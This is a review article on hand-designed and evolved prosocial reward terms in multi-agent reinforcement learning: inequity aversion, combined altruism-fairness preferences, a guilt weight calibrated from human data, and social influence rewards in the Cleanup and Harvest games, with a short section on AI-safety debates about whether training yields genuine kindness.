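# Evolved and hand-designed prosocial rewards in populations of learning agents

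## Social dilemmas, added rewards and the question of how altruism arises

Prosocial rewards are terms that researchers add to the reward of an artificial learning agent to make it cooperate where its own payoff would lead it to exploit others. The work is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and it draws on behavioural economics, social psychology and evolutionary biology. Many of the experiments come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In some, researchers wrote the added term by hand, often modelling it on a human motive such as guilt or envy. In others, they used simulated evolution to determine the term. The experiments with evolved rewards are relevant to an old puzzle in biology, how altruism can arise among competitors, and to the newer question of whether training could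 produce altruism in AI.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts step by step. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, its reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy, which in these experiments is a neural network. The rewards of one episode (a complete play of the game) add up to its return. Training shifts the policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. Formally, agent i adjusts its policy to maximise the expected value of

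Σₜ γᵗ rᵢᵗ

where rᵢᵗ is its reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At a common setting of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

The problem is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's surroundings include the others, whose policies change as they train. An action that earned reward early on may stop doing so later. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main obstacles in the field. It also distinguishes team settings, where all agents receive one common reward, from mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own reward and interests partly conflict. Social dilemmas are mixed-motive settings.

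### Sequential social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two players who follow their own interest end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

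Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas seldom involve a single choice. People cooperate over time, to varying degrees, and with only partial knowledge of what others are doing. Cooperation is therefore a property of an agent's whole policy rather than of any single action. A sequential social dilemma keeps the mixed incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma but spreads them over many steps in a simulated world, where agents must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

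For groups of more than two, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, based the definition on a Schelling diagram, a chart that takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling. Sort the policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and take one agent in a group of N while n of the others cooperate. Let C(n) be its average payoff if it cooperates as well, and D(n) its payoff if it defects. The diagram plots both curves against n. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

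- C(N−1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- C(N−1) > C(0): cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone among defectors.
- D(n) > C(n) for small n, for large n, or for both.

If defecting pays more when few others cooperate, the motive is *fear* of exploitation. If it pays more when many others cooperate, the motive is *greed*. Three classic two-player games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues list, make the smallest possible Schelling diagrams, with two points on each curve:

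| Game | C(0) | D(0) | C(1) | D(1) | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | greed |

Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* when defecting is the best policy over a short horizon and the damage to the group comes later. Most of the later experiments use two games, and both have this property.

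### Cleanup and Harvest

The standard versions put five agents on a grid. Each agent sees the 15-by-15 window of squares around it and earns +1 for every apple it eats. It can also fire a beam that penalizes another agent. A hit subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's, and under Hughes and colleagues' rules a miss has no penalty. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. At every step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until the river is saturated at 40% coverage. Apple growth falls linearly as waste accumulates and reaches zero at saturation. The river is already saturated when an episode begins, so no apples grow until some agent leaves the orchard and cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot eat apples. Economists call this a public goods dilemma because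 someone has to give up reward to provide a benefit that everyone shares.

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which cooperating means leaving some apples uneaten. An eaten apple may grow back, with a probability per step that depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. An empty square therefore takes an average of 20 steps to refill with three apples nearby, but 200 steps, a fifth of the episode, with only one. A patch that loses its last apple grows no more until the next episode.

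Each hit with the fining beam removes a total of 51 points from the two agents, so a group that protects its orchard by punishment can keep the apples growing and still finish with few points. In the first version of Harvest, which Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, a milder beam took the target out of play for 25 steps but deducted no points. Later papers also vary the map, the regrowth rates and the number of agents, so apple counts from different papers are rarely comparable.

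### Why selfish learners fail

Here, "selfish" means only that an agent's reward consists of its own payoff. Such an agent faces two obstacles to learning to clean in Cleanup. The benefit of cleaning arrives late and in another part of the map, where agents who stayed behind eat most of the apples, so the learning signal connecting cleaning with apples is faint. And once others do clean, staying in the orchard earns more reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast re-implementation of these games, reports results for seven agents. When agents learned from their own apples, the return was 0. When every agent received the group's total as its reward, the return was 970. The paper's Schelling diagram for the game shows greed, and it also shows that apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit.

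Harvest fails differently, because eating is rewarded from the start and learners become too good at it. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group did well at first only because its members moved at random and left plenty of apples behind. After about 900 episodes they had learned to head straight for the densest patches, and the apple stock began to collapse in every episode. At the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they acted randomly. In the SocialJax version without internal walls, selfish learners reached a return of 67, against 420 under a common reward. The motive for defecting in the diagram is fear, since one defector strips the patches that others are sparing and leaves them worse off for their restraint.

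The harvest of Perolat and colleagues' selfish agents eventually recovered to slightly above its original level. From about episode 1,500, the agents learned to knock one another out of play with the time-out beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. So selfish learning does not always lead to lasting collapse, and a harvest can rise because of conflict as well as restraint.

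The Schelling diagrams also call for some caution. These games are too complex for researchers to derive the curves from the rules, so they have to produce cooperators and defectors and let them play. Hughes and colleagues barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and took the cleaning beam away from some agents in Cleanup. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. The curves describe those policies, and different cooperators might change them.

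Large language models that could describe these dilemmas in words also failed to resolve them, so the trouble is not limited to small networks that learn slowly and cannot reason about what they are doing. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in extended versions of both games with hidden rules to discover. Five copies of one model played five trials on the same map and kept notes from one trial to the next. In the cleaning game, nearly every model's team relied on fewer cleaners as the trials went on, and some agents wrote down that they could leave the river to others. In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before the trial was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive the longest, but from the third trial almost all its agents concluded that sparing apples was not worthwhile because rivals took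 them.

### Added rewards and how to score them

Giving every agent the group's total reward helps in social dilemmas, as the SocialJax scores show, but it has drawbacks. The total does not show whose action earned it, so an idle agent receives the same reward as a busy one and may learn to stay idle. In SocialJax, agents that valued a co-player's apple half as much as their own did better in Cleanup than agents under the fully common reward. Hughes and colleagues also objected that training on the group's total assumes away the question they wanted to study, which was how individuals with their own interests come to cooperate.

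Their alternative keeps the rewards individual and adds a social term to each. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, write the sum as

total reward of agent i = rᵢᴱ + uᵢ

The extrinsic reward rᵢᴱ is the reward the game gives for apples, minus any fines. The intrinsic reward uᵢ is the term that a designer or an evolutionary process adds. It can depend on anything the agent has access to, such as a running total of what each other agent has recently eaten. An agent learns from the sum of the two rewards, but researchers judge the outcome by extrinsic reward alone, because otherwise a designer could raise the score just by increasing the intrinsic reward.

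Two measures recur throughout the literature. *Collective return* is the extrinsic reward of all agents over an episode, added up (some papers average it over agents or steps). *Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that economists apply to incomes. With Rᵢ for the return of agent i,

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Equality is 1 when all five agents have the same return. If three agents eat 100 apples each while the other two only clean and eat none, it is 0.6. If one agent takes everything, it is 0.2, the lowest possible value for a group of five when no return is negative. The measure becomes unreliable when fines push returns below zero, because the denominator can then shrink towards zero. Papers often add game-specific measures, such as the number of waste squares cleaned in Cleanup or the average step at which agents eat their apples in Harvest,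 which is later when they harvest sparingly.

Neither equality nor collective return is enough on its own. A group where everyone eats only one apple is perfectly equal, and a high collective return can hide exploitation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports Cleanup groups that gathered 1,530 apples while the poorest of the five agents earned nothing.

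### Two senses of altruism

The word "altruism" has two senses in this research. In the behavioural sense, an act is altruistic if it leaves the actor worse off and helps others. Cleaning the river qualifies whenever the cleaner would have eaten more by staying in the orchard. In the motivational sense, an agent is altruistic if its reward function gives positive weight to others' outcomes, so it is rewarded when they do well even if it gets no apples as a result.

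Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motives often occur separately. An agent may clean because others fine it when it stops, or because it has learned that it will get enough of the new apples itself. An agent whose reward does count others' apples may never find out that cleaning produces them. Guo and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* describes a case in which behaviour reveals little about motive. When five different language models shared one river, the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 saw that another agent never cleaned but kept cleaning. It earned far less than it did among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. Its cleaning was altruistic in the behavioural sense. In the shared orchard, however, the same model dropped its restraint once others stripped the trees. Its conduct is compatible with concern for the group and also with a plain judgement about which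 job was worth doing.

Researchers can at least read the reward functions of the small agents used in most of this literature, because they wrote or evolved them. But a reward function that includes information about others does not necessarily value their welfare. Mohamed and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which is estimating how another is doing, and motivational empathy, which is caring how they are doing. For example, a reward function might take every other agent's apple count as input and use it only to measure how far ahead its own agent is.

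### Niceness and the conditions of selection

People who work on AI safety worry about the motivational sense of altruism. A system that helps others only because helping has benefited it so far may stop once it is powerful enough not to need them. If training among other agents tended to produce real concern for others, it would also solve part of the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals.

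*Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) argues that this hope is misplaced, because training can produce kind behaviour without making kindness one of the system's values. Soares argues that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, presumably since kindness helped them to form alliances and win trust. Taking on some of another's goals is only one way to get those benefits, however. A reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read would also bring them. The shape that kindness took in humans also depended on many details of ancestral life and of the brain. If people imagine another's pain with the same machinery that handles their own, empathy comes easily to them, but an AI with a different architecture might respond to the same incentives without developing any. Even a system that did pick up some kindness might later examine its conflicting goals, decide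 that kindness had only ever been a tool, and replace it.

A serious reply in the discussion under the essay came from a reviewer of much of the writing on shard theory, which holds that a mind's values come from what it found rewarding during its own lifetime. The reviewer agreed that repeating the selection pressures behind human kindness would almost certainly fail, but thought it unnecessary, because engineers who understood the design evolution gave human minds could build something similar by other means. The reviewer added that an agent that already valued altruism and endorsed doing so would try to avoid changes to itself that removed it. The reply weakens the argument that AI will lack kindness because kindness had an unusual history, but it assumes knowledge of human social instincts that nobody yet has. The reviewer also conceded that getting a system to care about other agents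 at all is one of the hard parts. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts, agreed with Soares about evolution, saying that blind evolutionary search among AIs that might benefit from cooperating is a bad way to get kind ones.

Evolved prosocial rewards are a small version of the method that all three distrust. Wang and colleagues point out that evolutionary theory predicts no altruism when agents meet at random and each evolves its own reward function, so selection on individual success is unlikely to produce it. In group selection, a trait spreads because groups that have it outdo other groups, even if its carriers lose out to selfish members of their own group. Wang and colleagues adapted this idea by scoring each reward function on the return of the whole group that used it, and each policy on its own agent's return.

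To test Soares's argument, an experiment would have to start from reward functions without any built-in concern for others and select only on apples and fines. It would have to leave substitutes such as punishment available, because his first point is that selection may find another way to achieve the same results as kindness. The researchers would then have to examine the evolved reward function, since a cleaner river shows altruism only in the behavioural sense. The claim that concern for others depends on special conditions would be weaker if that concern appeared in run after run and survived new partners and new games, and stronger if it disappeared as soon as the experimenters mixed the groups or scored reward functions one agent at a time. Such experiments cannot test his point about reflection, because these agents never examine or rewrite their own reward functions.

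## Inequity aversion: penalties for having more or less than others

Hughes and colleagues took their social reward term from an economic theory of fairness. The term penalizes an agent for earning less than others and also for earning more. It depends only on the gap between the agent's payoff and theirs, not on others' welfare as such, so the penalty can shrink because lower earners gain or because higher earners lose. This explains much of what went right and wrong in the experiments.

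### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed the theory in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* to explain why people behave selfishly in some laboratory games and cooperatively in others. In a dozen experiments where people could pay into a common fund but could not punish free riders, 73% of the 1,042 subjects paid nothing in the last round. In an experiment that let people punish each other at a cost to themselves, about 80% contributed everything they had.

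Fehr and Schmidt argued that one assumption covers both results: some people dislike unequal outcomes. A player i who receives payoff xᵢ in a group of N has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weight α scales the penalty for having less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and β scales the penalty for having more (advantageous inequity). Each player compares itself with every other player but ignores inequality among the others. Dividing by N−1 keeps the penalties from growing with group size.

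In a two-player game, a richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the richer player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought so implausible that they required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A poorer player with α = 4 would be willing to give up a dollar to make the richer one lose $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that β is never larger than α, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

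### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

This utility function needs one payoff per player. In Cleanup and Harvest, rewards arrive one apple at a time, and two agents who eat equally often seldom eat on the same step. If agents compared the rewards of a single step, whoever had just eaten would look rich and everyone else poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a smoothed trace, a running total of its rewards that fades with time:

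eⱼᵗ = γλ · eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ a second number that makes the trace fade faster. Take γλ = 0.975 as an illustration. If one agent ate an apple on the last step and another eats one now, their traces are 0.975 and 1, which is close to equal. Every agent observes all the traces at every step, and its intrinsic reward is

uᵢᵗ = − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

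(This formula corrects a misprint in the last term of the original paper's version.) Hughes and colleagues loosely call the α term envy and the β term guilt. Below, an "envious" or "guilty" agent is one whose reward contains the corresponding term.

They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose five agents have traces of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The leader is 3 ahead of each of the others, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 0.15. Each of the others is 3 behind the leader and level with the rest, so envy reduces its reward by 5 × 3/4 = 3.75, almost four apples' worth, in a single step.

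The guilt penalty is comparatively small at each step, but it applies at every step until the trace has faded. With γλ = 0.975, the trace left by one apple adds up to 40 over time. An agent that leads everyone by that apple would lose a total of 0.05 × 40 = 2 to guilt, before discounting, for an apple that gives a reward of 1. For the same reason, the agents' weights are not directly comparable with human ones. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. People in those studies typically judged a final division of money, whereas the agents are penalized at every step of a long game.

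### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, and compared them with groups that had no social term. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, they divided the labour, with two of them consistently cleaning large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose well above that of the selfish learners. Envy did not help in Cleanup.

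In Harvest, by contrast, envy improved the harvest and how long the apples lasted much more than guilt did, which brought a small improvement. A single envious agent among five was enough, because it fined agents that took too much and the others learned to hold back. The fines took away so much reward, however, that the collective return rose far less than the number of apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as grossly inefficient and point out that people in laboratory games also waste a lot on punishment.

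The formula shows why an envious agent would accept a loss to fine another agent. A hit takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's trace. The target then drops out of the sum of those who are ahead until its trace recovers. The envious agent gains no apples directly, but its reward improves because the target is worse off, and apples are spared as a by-product.

### What happens when the penalty comes late

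Hughes and colleagues suspected that the penalties worked by helping agents handle the long delay between an act and its effect on the orchard. An agent that grabs apples gets ahead of the others, so the guilt penalty immediately lowers its reward, long before the orchard declines. The researchers call this an "early warning system".

An experiment tested the idea by delaying the intrinsic reward, so that agents got the penalties some time after the situation that had caused them. With the delay, guilt no longer raised the return in Cleanup, and envy no longer protected the apples in Harvest, where effective policing developed only if the penalty coincided with the overeating.

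The experiment separates two explanations of why the inequity-aversion terms work. The first is that they make grabbing apples no longer worthwhile. If that were all, a moderate delay in the penalty should matter little to a capable learner, because the total penalty would be almost the same. The second is that the terms make good behaviour easier to discover, by giving the agent a signal right after the relevant act. The delay removed the benefit, which favours the second explanation, at least for learners of this kind. The agents therefore need not have learned anything about the distant consequences of overeating, because they learned to avoid an immediate penalty that also discouraged it.

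### Why each aversion suits one game

Guilt works well in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, which makes apples grow for others to eat. Envy does not encourage cleaning. A cleaner is usually behind the agents in the orchard, and it falls further behind when they eat the apples its work produces. An envious agent can fine the free riders, but this does not make cleaning itself more attractive.

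Agents in Harvest cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, since there is nothing to provide. Whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly, so guilt is a noisy guide to which apples to spare. A fine, by contrast, can penalize an agent when and where it takes too much.

Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which works with short-term payoffs in a large group. Let a cooperator earn c and a defector a larger amount d, whatever the others do, and let p be the share of the group that cooperates. The average payoff is then d − p(d − c), which puts a defector p(d − c) above the average. Guilt with weight β reduces the defector's payoff to

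d − βp(d − c)

This is less than c only if βp is greater than 1. Guilt therefore makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting only once enough others cooperate. With a weight of 2, roughly what the small per-step penalty added up to in the illustration above, more than half the group must already be cooperating.

The argument for envy depends on the assumption that the fines it provokes hurt defectors more than cooperators, by an amount k. An agent then does better by cooperating when k(1 − p) is greater than 1, that is, when few agents cooperate. So envy can start cooperation among defectors, but its effect weakens as more agents cooperate, while guilt can maintain cooperation that already exists. Hughes and colleagues relate this to the order in which agents learn. In Cleanup, the earliest learned behaviour produces several cooperators, so there is already cooperation for guilt to maintain.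 In Harvest, the agents first learn to eat everything, so there are defectors for envious agents to fine.

The weak point is the assumption that mainly defectors are fined. Hughes and colleagues argue that keeping away from the policing agent may itself be cooperative behaviour in Harvest, and that enforcers may avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but the envy term gives agents an incentive to fine anyone who is ahead, including those who are ahead through luck or skill rather than defection.

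### Giving and taking between two players

Three small games show the motives without the ecology. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button.

- In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can send those it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- In *Give apples*, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right one, and can add apples to the right room at no cost to itself.
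- In *Take apples*, the left agent again starts with twice as many, and the right agent can remove the uneaten apples from the left room without getting any of them.

Selfish agents had no reason to press any of the buttons and did not press them. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in Give apples. They also did so in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own harvest, which makes it altruism in the behavioural sense. Envious agents pressed the button in Take apples, destroying the richer agent's food without gaining anything themselves.

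The model was built to reproduce human choices like these, but it does so only roughly. In the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger, most people give between 10% and 50%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that their formula predicts giving nothing if β is below 0.5 and giving half if it is above. In one experiment they cite, 60% of subjects gave an amount in between. A penalty that rises faster as the lead grows would fix this but make the formula more complicated.

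### Guilty agents among selfish ones

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". In Cleanup, guilt produced cooperation only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group. They are exploitable because the guilt penalty depends only on agents that have less. If a selfish agent stays in the orchard and eats more than anyone else, a guilty agent receives no penalty for that gap and has no added reason to fine the free rider. The guilty agent keeps providing apples to help those that are behind, even though the free rider eats them too.

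Fehr and Schmidt had analysed mixed groups of people in the same terms. In their game, each dollar a player contributes returns an amount a, less than a dollar, to every member of the group. A player whose guilt, β, is below 1 − a never contributes. In a common laboratory version, with four players and a = 0.5, one such player makes zero contributions the only equilibrium, because the others mind being behind the free rider more than being ahead. From bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt estimated that about 40% of people have enough guilt to contribute. The chance that four random people all do is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

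Punishment changes the calculation. One person who is willing to contribute and minds being behind can then keep everyone else contributing, provided that punishing is cheap enough. If it costs the enforcer c to take 1 from a free rider, the condition for a lone enforcer is

c < α / ((N − 1)(1 + α))

With the same estimates of human preferences, 61% of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation. For fines in Cleanup and Harvest, c is 1/50, or 0.02, so in a group of five any α above about 0.09 would meet the condition. This fits the finding that one envious agent can enforce cooperation in Harvest, although the theory describes fully rational players in a much simpler game. The theory also suggests why the learning agents waste so much. Rational players respond to the threat of a fine, so nobody has to impose one, whereas learning agents find out about fines by being fined.

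A designer who cannot be sure who else will be in the group therefore has a difficult choice between guilt and envy. Guilt sacrifices little reward and leads to useful work, but only if enough agents in the group feel it. Envy can work when only a minority feel it, but it does so by causing harm. Selection on individual returns would favour neither, since a guilty cleaner eats less than the free riders in its group and an enforcer gives up reward to impose fines that benefit everyone. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve in learning agents. Later work used selection to set the weights on the same traces, as described under "Reward networks evolved by group return".

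### When equality pulls everyone down

In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues retrained the inequity-averse agent with PPO, a newer learning algorithm, and tuned its weights for each game. Their results give some support to the case for guilt in Cleanup. Groups of five averaged 964 points, against 248 for selfish learners, and the poorest agent earned 96. The more productive but very unequal Cleanup groups described earlier consisted of agents that simply valued others' gains, so inequity aversion made groups somewhat more equal but less productive by comparison. The benefit over selfish learners depended heavily on group size. With three agents the score was 820 against 373, but with seven it was 345 against 313, and the runs varied so much that this last difference means little. For groups of three and of seven, tuning set the envy weight to zero and the guilt weight to 0.03, close to the value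 Hughes and colleagues had found.

In Harvest, groups of seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points, against 211 for selfish learners. In some runs the inequity-averse agents fired at one another, and in others they almost stopped harvesting. Their average has a margin of error of more than 4,500 points either way, but the runs show that envy does not reliably lead to useful policing. When every agent has reason to fine whoever is ahead, the group can lose more points to fines than it gains from the whole harvest.

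In Cleanup, agents with strong guilt, meaning a heavy penalty on being ahead, stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the trace, which records only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Agents can avoid this lead by not eating, and if none of them eat, there is no inequality to penalize.

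Something similar happens when agents earn different rewards for the same apple. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a version of Harvest with a time-out beam instead of fines. Five agents got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did, and the penalty for being behind became so large that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Fehr and Schmidt had predicted this kind of problem, because efficiency and equality conflict as soon as a public good is worth more to some people than to others.

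Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare each agent with its own record. They replace the trace by its position between the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far:

(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

An agent at the top of a low range then counts as equal to one at the top of a high range. The weights also differ between agents, so that those with more power over the environment have a stronger social term, and agents learn the traces of distant agents from those they can see. With these changes, both types of agent kept harvesting and used the beam less. The new measure no longer reflects the fact that one group earns a third as much per apple as the other. It shows which agents are holding back relative to what they could do, which may be what cooperation requires, but this is a different idea of fairness from the original formula's.

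### Adding altruism to fairness

Inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to want others to do well once they have caught up. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a preference for equal shares with a direct interest in others' rewards. The paper has the layout of a 2022 conference, but the team posted it in July 2026. For two agents, the quantity that each tries to maximise is

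(w · R_self^ρ + (1 − w) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the discounted reward that an agent goes on to collect in the rest of the episode. The weight w says how much the agent's own return counts. The number ρ, at most 1, says how much an uneven split hurts. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and as ρ falls, the smaller of the two returns matters more. A separate term of the same form handles negative returns.

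In most runs w was 0.3, so each agent valued the other's return more than twice as highly as its own. Suppose such an agent must choose between 5 points each and 10 points for the other with none for itself. At ρ = 1 it prefers the second option, which has a value of 7 against 5 for the even split. At ρ = 0.2, the setting for the main Cleanup runs, the fairness part lowers the value of the second option to 1.7, so the agent prefers the even split to giving up all its points.

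The formula also uses future rewards, rather than the past rewards tracked by the traces of Hughes and colleagues, so an agent that is cleaning now and will eat later does not count as poor. Wei and colleagues compared their agents with three baselines, using groups of two agents. In Cleanup, they made the task harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time.

| What the agent maximises | Cleanup, points per step | Cleanup runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest, points per step |
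|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Average reward of the group | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

The combined preference did best in both games, and inequity aversion did worse than plain selfishness in Harvest. The difference in who cleaned was smaller when the beam always worked. In that case, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the combined preference and in 3 of 10 with inequity aversion.

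When the two numbers were varied separately, more weight on the other agent's return increased total cleaning in Cleanup and kept the harvest from declining in Harvest. More fairness hardly changed how much cleaning was done, but it divided the work and the apples more evenly. The division was no longer even when altruism was extreme and fairness only mild. This suggests that altruism led agents to do the work and fairness led them to share it, which would explain why inequity aversion alone achieved little here.

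Groups of two are an easy test, however, because each agent has only one partner to consider and a free rider cannot go unnoticed among several cleaners. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed for all methods. Wei and colleagues also note that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so the preference probably leaves them as open to exploitation as guilt does. They tested the preference only in pairs where both agents had it.

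### A guilt weight taken from human data

All these teams chose their weights by trying out values and keeping those that worked. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (August 2026), Mehta and Shah tried to measure the weight in people instead. They used a public dataset in which 40 volunteers in a brain scanner chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in a volunteer's happiness after a bad result for the partner when the volunteer, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Their estimate was 1.118.

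They then trained two agents on a similar lottery game. When the deciding agent takes the risk and the partner's result falls short of the lottery's average, the decider loses 1.118 times the shortfall. This guilt penalty covers only harm that followed from the agent's own decision, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents are penalized for any lead, including one they did nothing to cause.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
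|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

Agents with the human weight came closest to the human rate of safe choices. They were about 13 times closer than agents with a weight of 1, as measured by KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. But their total return was lower than that of selfish agents, 18.4 against 22.7.

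The match is weak evidence that the measurement worked. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with every weight in the table and with a negative weight. Although the title mentions neural grounding, Mehta and Shah used only the choices and happiness ratings, not the brain images. The estimate is also in points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents' reward uses it as a multiplier on money lost, and the data give no reason to expect the two scales to coincide. The share of safe choices rises with every increase in the weight, so a short search for the best value would also have found a match. Each weight had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the shares would vary if training were repeated.

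## Social influence: a reward for changing what others do

An inequity-averse agent has to know what every other agent has earned. Agents that train independently may be able to watch one another act but not see one another's rewards, so Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a social reward that does not require this knowledge. An agent earns a bonus when its action changes what another agent is likely to do, whether the change leaves the other agent better or worse off. Groups with the bonus still gathered more than selfish groups in both Cleanup and Harvest, so the improvement must have come from something other than concern for others.

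### From counterfactual actions to a reward

Suppose agent k has just acted, and agent j chooses its own action knowing what k did. Jaques and colleagues compute k's influence on j in four steps:

1. Take the probabilities that j's policy gives to each of its actions, given what k actually did.
2. Replace k's action with others that k could have taken in the same situation (counterfactual actions), and compute j's probabilities again for each. Everything else stays fixed, including what j sees and what its network has stored from earlier steps.
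3. Average j's probabilities over k's possible actions, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The result is j's *marginal policy*, which describes how j would act if it took no account of k's choice.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from step 1 are from the marginal policy.

The standard measure for the last step is the KL divergence. With sⱼ for what j observes, aₖ and aⱼ for the two agents' actions, and a sum over all the agents that k might influence, the reward is

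cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

where D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)). Agent k learns from a weighted sum of cₖ and its extrinsic reward.

For example, let j go north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays put, and let k do each half the time. Under its marginal policy, j goes north with probability 0.5. If k moves, its influence reward is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

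The reward is in nats because it is computed with natural logarithms. Staying put also earns 0.37, because it shifts j's probabilities just as far in the other direction. If j ignored k, both actions would earn nothing.

The reward also depends on how predictable k is. If k moves 90% of the time, j's marginal probability of going north rises to 0.82. Another move then makes little difference to j, so k receives only 0.025 nats for moving, but 1.24 nats for staying put, which is now rare. An agent that always did the same thing would have no influence by this measure.

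The average of the reward over k's actions, weighted by how often k takes them, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

I(Aₖ; Aⱼ) = Σ p(aₖ) · D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ]

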